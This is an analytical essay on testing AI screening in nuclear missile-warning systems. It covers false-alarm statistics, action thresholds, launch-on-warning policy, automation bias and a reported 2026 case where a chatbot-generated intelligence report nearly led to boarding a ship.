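Extreme-value methods use the most extreme results in a small sample to predict those in a larger one, as an engineer might use past floods to estimate the worst flood in a century. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer. The ten highest probabilities lay close to a straight line on a suitable scale, and the researchers extended that line to larger numbers of questions. When they used 900 questions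 to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

A warning agency could do something similar with the scores a model gives to quiet periods. Scoring every ten-minute window for twenty years would produce about a million scores, and the agency could extrapolate from the highest ones to estimate how often a score would pass the alert threshold. Using 20 years of scores to predict 3,000 years is a 150-fold extrapolation, within the thousandfold range that Jones and colleagues tested. Predicting a million years would require a 50,000-fold extrapolation, far beyond that range.

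Even a good forecast of the false-alarm rate might be too imprecise. If an alert is about as likely to be real as false, a tenfold error in the false-alarm rate matters as much as a tenfold error in the attack rate, so the chance that the alert is real could again be anywhere from 9% to 91%.

The method also assumes that the untested inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this is false, though they note that adversaries may change their questions in response to the model. In missile warning, the assumption can fail even without an adversary. The false alarm of November 1979 came from a training tape, not from an extreme case of ordinary sunlight or sensor noise, so no extrapolation from 20 years of ordinary scores could have predicted how often someone would load such a tape.

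### Starting again after an update

A test record applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing one fault can introduce another, with no limit on how much worse the new one may be. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Retraining a neural network is a larger change than most fixes, because it can alter the model's response to almost any input.

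If a contractor replaced its model every year, no version would have more than one year of live experience, and the upper bound would never fall below three false alarms a year. Replaying the 20-year recording would take only about 29 hours at a tenth of a second per decision, and a replay without any false alarms would bring the bound back to 0.15. But that result would be much weaker evidence if the developers had used the recording to train the new model or correct the old one's mistakes. They could keep half of the recording for testing only, but that would double the bound to 0.3.

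Leaving the software unchanged would preserve its record, but also any known faults. Even then, new satellites, new missiles and more frequent peaceful launches would change its inputs. A participant in the National Academies workshop said more generally that estimates for rare events need to be recalculated as systems change.

An agency could trust an update somewhat more because it resembles the previous version, but even a small chance of a new fault would matter. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes a false alarm every ten years on average. That adds 0.001 false alarms a year to the expected rate, as much as the developer claimed for the whole system. It would take about 23 years without a false alarm to reduce the 1% chance to 0.1%, and the contractor would probably have updated the model again long before then.

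## Deciding what an alert may trigger

No practical test can show that false alarms are as rare as a developer claims, so the people who receive an alert have to act without knowing exactly how likely it is to be real. How much that matters depends on what they are about to do.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose that, after an alert, the chance of an attack is *p*. Acting when there is no attack does an amount of harm *C*, and failing to act during an attack does an amount of harm *M*. The expected harm is then (1 − *p*) × *C* from acting and *p* × *M* from not acting. Acting is better when:

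*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

**act if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *M*)**

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If failing to act is 99 times as bad as acting wrongly, the threshold is 1%. In their study of Pearl Harbor, Blum and Paté-Cornell treated an attack without warning as 100,000 times as bad as an alert. By this formula, an alert was justified at any chance of attack above 0.001%, which is consistent with their model recommending one while its estimated probability of attack was still low.

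The ratio *M* ÷ *C* is also the largest number of false alarms worth accepting for each real alert. If the ratio is 99, a government should act on a type of alert when at most 99 are false for each real one.

*M* includes only the harm that acting would have prevented, so it is easy to overestimate. A retaliatory launch can't stop warheads already in flight, so most of the deaths in an attack would occur whether or not the president launched, and they don't count towards *M*. *M* does include the loss of missiles that the attack would destroy on the ground, along with whatever the country could still have achieved by using them.

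### Officers, bombers and missiles

The table applies the threshold to three actions, assuming one attack per 1,000 years and 99% detection. The ratios are illustrative, and readers may reasonably prefer others.

| Action | Assumed *M* ÷ *C* | Chance of attack needed | False alarms the action can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking a duty officer | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 990 a year |
| Dispersing bombers | 100 | 1% | 1 in 10 years |
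| Launching missiles | 0.001 | 99.9% | 1 in 1 million years |

An alert in the running example has a 0.1% chance of being real, which is about 1,000 times the threshold for waking an officer. The system could raise almost three false alarms a day before waking someone stopped being worthwhile. In practice the limit would be lower, because each alert does more harm once officers are tired and have begun to ignore the system.

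Bombers are vulnerable on the ground, and Marsh writes that they depend on early warning to get into the air in time. They can also turn back, so dispersing them on a false warning does far less harm than a launch. Even so, the probability that an ordinary alert is real is only a tenth of the assumed threshold for dispersal. In the earlier example of a 20-day crisis with a 10% chance of attack, an alert had a 64% chance of being real, which is well above the threshold.

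Commanders can also divide the action into smaller steps. If preparing the bombers for take-off by mistake does a hundredth of the harm of dispersing them by mistake, and preparing them gives most of the same protection, then the threshold for preparing them is about a 0.01% chance of attack, and an ordinary alert is enough to justify it. In March 1980, bomber command similarly changed its readiness during a five-minute false alarm.

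Dispersing bombers uses fuel and risks accidents, and an adversary who sees them take off may conclude that an attack is coming. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, suggest that a president might prepare submarines and land-based missiles but keep the bombers on the ground, to limit escalation if the warning proves false. A crisis makes an alert more credible, but it also makes a mistaken response more dangerous. If that raised *C* tenfold, the threshold for dispersal would rise from 1% to about 9%.

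If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 1,000 times as bad as failing to retaliate before impact, as assumed in the table, then only one false alarm in a million years would be tolerable for a launch. By the rule of three, showing that a system met this standard would take about three million years without a false alarm.

### How the conferences filter alerts

American officers have to go through up to three conferences before the most dangerous actions become possible. In the running example, based on NORAD's counts, the chance that a conference concerned a real attack was about 1 in 144,000 for display conferences on possible threats and 1 in 870 for threat assessment conferences. By the illustrative ratios, a 1 in 144,000 chance justifies waking an officer, and a 1 in 870 chance justifies preparing bombers but not dispersing them. Both chances are far too low to justify a launch.

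Several stages can filter out false alarms effectively if each one adds evidence. Suppose that each of three conferences lets through one false alarm in 100, for unrelated reasons. Only one false alarm in a million would get through all three. If a real attack had a 99% chance of passing each stage, it would pass all three 97% of the time. But if all three conferences relied on the same faulty display, a false alarm that got through the first would probably get through the others too.

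The time the conferences take can itself expose a false alarm. Marsh notes that if the system predicts an impact in 10 minutes and the officers are still talking after 15, there has probably been no launch. But a submarine-launched missile leaves so little time that she thought each conference might have to last only 30 seconds. Officers would then have little chance to find new evidence, so the conferences would be least able to screen out false alarms when the president had the least time to correct a mistake.

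Marsh also argues that if officers have judged one alarm false, a second alarm only supports the conclusion that the system has failed. This inference is risky unless they have found the fault. In a real attack, the satellite report usually comes before the radar report. Officers who had already dismissed the satellite report would take the radar report as more evidence of a fault, although under the two-sensor rule it should count as confirmation of an attack.

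### Where AI screening is easiest to defend

AI screening is easiest to defend when its mistakes do little harm and people can correct them. Flagging an extra event for a duty officer risks only an unnecessary telephone call. Hiding an event is more dangerous because people may not notice the mistake, but it can still be justified when an attack is very unlikely.

Suppose a program screens possible threats before officers hold a display conference, and it hides 90% of the false ones and 1% of the real ones. Before screening, each possible threat has about a 1 in 144,000 chance of being real. For a hidden one, the odds are multiplied by 0.01 ÷ 0.9, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 13 million. That is below the assumed threshold for waking an officer, and the number of conferences would fall from about 143 a year to 14.

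During the 20-day crisis, however, a possible threat hidden by the same program would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being real, far above the threshold for waking an officer. Officers should see every possible threat during such a crisis, and the program should only help them decide which to examine first. Even in quiet times, a hidden threat would pass that threshold if the program hid more than about 13% of real attacks, and the argument for letting it hide threats would fail. Its developers could measure that percentage only with simulations and test launches.

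Decisions about bombers are harder to delegate. Faster detection would help because crews need time to take off. A program could reasonably prompt them to go to their aircraft, which takes little effort and is easy to reverse, while a commander decided whether the bombers should take off.

AI screening is hardest to defend when its output could lead directly to a launch. Given the assumed harms, the program would have to distinguish a 99% chance of attack from a 99.9% chance, and nobody has any real attacks to check such figures against. Requiring a person to approve the launch would help only if that person could examine the evidence. Falcone and colleagues begin their article with a fictional sergeant who used to check missile warnings against the raw sensor data. New machine-learning software has made the data inaccessible to him, and he has less than two minutes to evaluate and report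 the warning, so he can add almost nothing to the software's assessment.

### Launching before impact

Marsh compared two policies for retaliating before an enemy's missiles land. With launch on warning, the president may act on a low-confidence NORAD report based on one kind of sensor. With launch under attack, the president waits until a second kind of sensor confirms the report, which may use up all the decision time if a submarine fired the missile.

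She estimated the minimum average wait for an accidental nuclear war under two policies. Under launch on warning it was one year, the average time between single false alarms. Under launch under attack it was 19,500 years, the average time between double false alarms. She concluded that launch on warning would put the president in the "hot" seat nearly once a year, and that even once in a four-year term would be too often.

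The second sensor makes a mistaken launch less likely, but perhaps by much less than these figures suggest. An average wait of one year assumes that the president would launch in response to every such false alarm. Marsh's definition of launch on warning also requires the sensor site to confirm the threat, and she wrote that the site had detected no launch in any of NORAD's six false alarms. By that definition, none of the six would have led to a launch. The figure of 19,500 years falls to about a century if 1% of false alarms share a cause. The second sensor would then make mistaken launches about 100 times rarer instead of 19,500 times.

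Whether any of these alerts would justify a launch depends on the ratio of *M* to *C*. The table uses the probabilities from earlier sections to show how bad a failure to launch would have to be, compared with starting a war by mistake, to justify launching.

| Evidence | Chance of attack | Launching is justified only if *M* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, ordinary day | 0.1% | 1,010 times *C* |
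| One sensor, 20-day crisis | 64% | 0.55 times *C* |
| Two sensors, ordinary day, 1% of false alarms with a common cause | 9% | 10 times *C* |
| Two sensors, ordinary day, no common causes | 95% | 0.05 times *C* |
| Two sensors, 20-day crisis, 1% of false alarms with a common cause | 99.4% | 0.006 times *C* |

Supporters of launching early argue that *M* can be very large. If a first strike could destroy most of a country's missiles, waiting might leave it unable to retaliate. Barrett reports that some Russian analysts prefer launch on warning for this reason, and that similar arguments led the United States and the Soviet Union to develop the option during the Cold War. According to Falcone and colleagues, American officials feared in the 1970s that thousands of Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos and the command posts needed to order a response. In 1979, the United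 States adopted a policy of launching before impact.

The policy is also meant to prevent attacks. An enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to strike, so being prepared to launch early may lower the base rate of attacks. If it lowered the rate from one attack in 1,000 years to one in 2,000, it would prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. Assuming a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack, the policy would then be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than one mistaken launch in 2,000 years. Marsh's figure of 19,500 years easily meets that condition. To meet it if double false alarms came once a century, the president would have to recognise at least 19 in 20 as false.

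The case for waiting is strongest when enough weapons would survive an attack. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles probably survive a Russian first strike. They also cite an analysis in which the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target than before the strike, because Russia would have emptied many of its own silos. If these results are right, the United States would lose far less by waiting than planners feared in the 1970s. But surviving missiles are useful only if someone can still order their launch, so the case for waiting also depends on communications surviving.

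Other countries may not be able to wait as safely, and their warning systems may be worse. Barrett describes a hypothetical case in which Russia has an unreliable northern radar and has lost one of its warning satellites. Another satellite detects flares near American missile fields, but orbital debris destroys it before it can send more data. Russian officers can't tell whether they have seen a launch, a fire at a gas plant or reflected sunlight. If they also believed their missiles would not survive an attack, they would have a strong reason to act on very weak evidence.

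Falcone and colleagues use "launch under attack" more loosely than Marsh, to mean the option of launching on a warning of medium or high confidence. They propose a compromise called "decide under attack", an idea from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president could respond to a warning by ordering a delayed retaliation, and would cancel it if the warning proved false. If an attack killed the president or cut communications, the forces would carry out the order.

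Delaying a launch order so that it could be cancelled would greatly reduce *C*, because a mistaken order would no longer have to start a war. It would also reduce an enemy's incentive to destroy the leadership first. But the forces would launch unless they received a cancellation, so a failure to deliver it could be catastrophic. If a false alarm led to a delayed order once every ten years and one cancellation in 100 failed, a mistaken launch would happen about once every 1,000 years, as often as a real attack in the running example.

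Falcone and colleagues recognise a version of this danger, in which an adversary might send convincing false signals to several systems, wait for the president to give the order, and then cut communications. They reply that without a real attack, other ways of communicating would still be available. That is plausible, but the backup links would have to be independent of whatever caused the false alarm and the first communications failure.

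### How people respond to rare alerts

The thresholds are useful only if people judge probabilities well and pay attention to the evidence. In experiments on other tasks, people often did neither, even when they had relevant training.

Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978), in *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 gave it. The most common answer, from 27 people, was 95%, which ignores the base rate.

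People can also miss rare targets. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Warning officers face a rate of real attacks far below 1%, though they don't have to find a missile in a picture without help. If they missed 30% of the real attacks flagged by a detector that catches 99% of attacks, the whole system would catch only about 69%.

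Automation can make both kinds of mistake more likely. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid gave no alert about a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although other instruments showed it was wrong. The exact percentages are a poor guide to how NORAD's trained warning crews would perform, because the participants were students.

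Falcone and colleagues suggest a reason why missile warning could encourage this bias. Because attacks are so rare, a program will almost always report correctly that there is no attack, and operators may conclude that it is highly reliable. When it did raise an alert, they might trust it because the program had been right in thousands of easy cases.

Frequent simulated attacks in exercises might help officers recognise a real one. But if half of all alerts in training were attacks, officers could also learn to expect half of the alerts on duty to be attacks. Instructors would have to include many false alarms and explain that real attacks are far rarer than simulated ones.

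### Estimating the risk of a mistaken launch

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, combined false alarms, crises and launch decisions in one model to estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch because it wrongly believed the other had attacked. The model starts with American conference counts from 1977 to 1983 and estimates how often an alarm would reach national leaders and how often they would respond by launching. It sets the most likely rate of crises at about one every 50 years, with each lasting 13 to 30 days. They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

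The median estimate was a 0.9% chance of a mistaken launch per year. At a constant 0.9%, the chance over 50 years would be 36%. The 90% interval ran from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range, so the model provides little basis for judging whether the risk is small or alarming. When the researchers assumed that leaders would never launch by mistake outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%.

A mistaken launch by one country is a real attack on the other. If half of the mistaken launches in the model were Russian, those launches alone would put the rate of real attacks on the United States at roughly 0.45% a year, about 4.5 times the rate in the running example. Better warning in Russia could therefore lower the base rate for the United States.

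Fewer false alarms reduce the estimated risk less than proportionally because of how the model estimates the chance that an alarm will move from a threat assessment conference to a missile attack conference. The American data contained no known case of this, so Barrett and colleagues used the same reasoning as Laplace's rule of succession. If none of *n* false alarms has reached the higher level, the rule gives the next one an average chance of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) of doing so. Assuming fewer past false alarms leaves less evidence that officers stop them, which raises this chance.

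The table is a simplified version of that calculation for the 37 years the model covers.

| False alarms per year | Expected number in 37 years | Average chance that the next one reaches the president | Expected number reaching the president per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 2.6% | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 18% | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 42% | 0.004 |

In this version, a tenfold reduction in false alarms lowers the number that reach the president by only about a third. Barrett and colleagues present the rule as a way to estimate an unknown probability. It could also be read as an assumption that officers trust rare alarms more, but Barrett and colleagues did not observe officers doing this.

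The result also assumes that false alarms had always been rarer, because the model changes their rate for the whole period from 1975 to 2012. A new AI system would not change the record of past false alarms. If false alarms fell tenfold from now on and officers behaved as before, the number reaching the president would also fall tenfold. It would fall by less if officers came to trust the new system too much, as experiments on automation bias suggest they might. The model can't show how likely that is.

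Laplace's rule is even less informative about whether a leader would launch in response to a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a president to consider a nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and it did not lead to a launch. From that one case, the rule puts the chance that the next leader in that position would launch at one in three. The estimate mostly reflects how little anyone knows, and Barrett and colleagues say that their method's weaknesses may be most obvious here.

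Comparing the model with history doesn't help much either. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken nuclear war would be good evidence against an annual risk above 8%. Their average estimate of 2% is consistent with that record, but so is an estimate of 0.01%.

The model is more useful for comparing changes in policy, because some of the doubtful assumptions affect both sides of the comparison. Barrett and colleagues examined two changes that leave the number of false alarms the same:

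| Change | Median yearly risk if one country adopts it | If both do |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Keeping forces at a lower alert level half of the time | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Moving submarines away helps because it gives officers more time to resolve an alarm. The model assumes that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved falls exponentially with time. If resolving one takes two minutes on average, 22% remain unresolved after three minutes but only about 0.1% after 14. If officers still had only three minutes, a detector would have to prevent more than 99% of the alarms to leave as few unresolved.

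Both changes have drawbacks. A country could promise to keep its submarines away and then bring them close for a surprise attack, so each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise. Lowering the alert level is safe only if the other side can't tell when it has happened. Otherwise, an enemy would know when to strike.

### An AI report that nearly led to action

A 2026 case shows that people can act on a false positive from AI even when they have more than a few minutes to check it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship. Some of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing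 to board it and aircraft were already in the air.

Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of AI. The analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result in the format of a standard intelligence report, which military officials trust, and sent it out. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

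The account comes from four anonymous sources, though not every detail came from all four. Neither the Pentagon nor the command where the intelligence originated responded to CNN. CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

The ship's case has the same base-rate problem as a missile warning. Suppose that one cargo in 100,000 contained parts for a nuclear weapon, and that a chatbot recognised every such cargo but wrongly flagged one innocent cargo in 10,000. About 10 of every 11 ships it flagged would be innocent. The analyst may have had good reason to suspect this ship, which would make the alert more likely to be correct. But boarding a Chinese vessel risked armed conflict, so the military needed much stronger evidence to do that than to inspect the manifest again.

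The standard format probably made the claim harder to judge. A reader could not see that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and the second use of AI made the report look more authoritative without adding evidence. If several officers had then approved the operation from the same report, their approvals would not have been independent checks.

The final check worked, but Lillis and Cohen give reasons to doubt that such checks are routine. Officials told them that parts of the government use different AI tools and safety standards, with no common rules for verifying the results. Several sources said that younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools uncritically, and that AI has increased the pressure to produce reports quickly.
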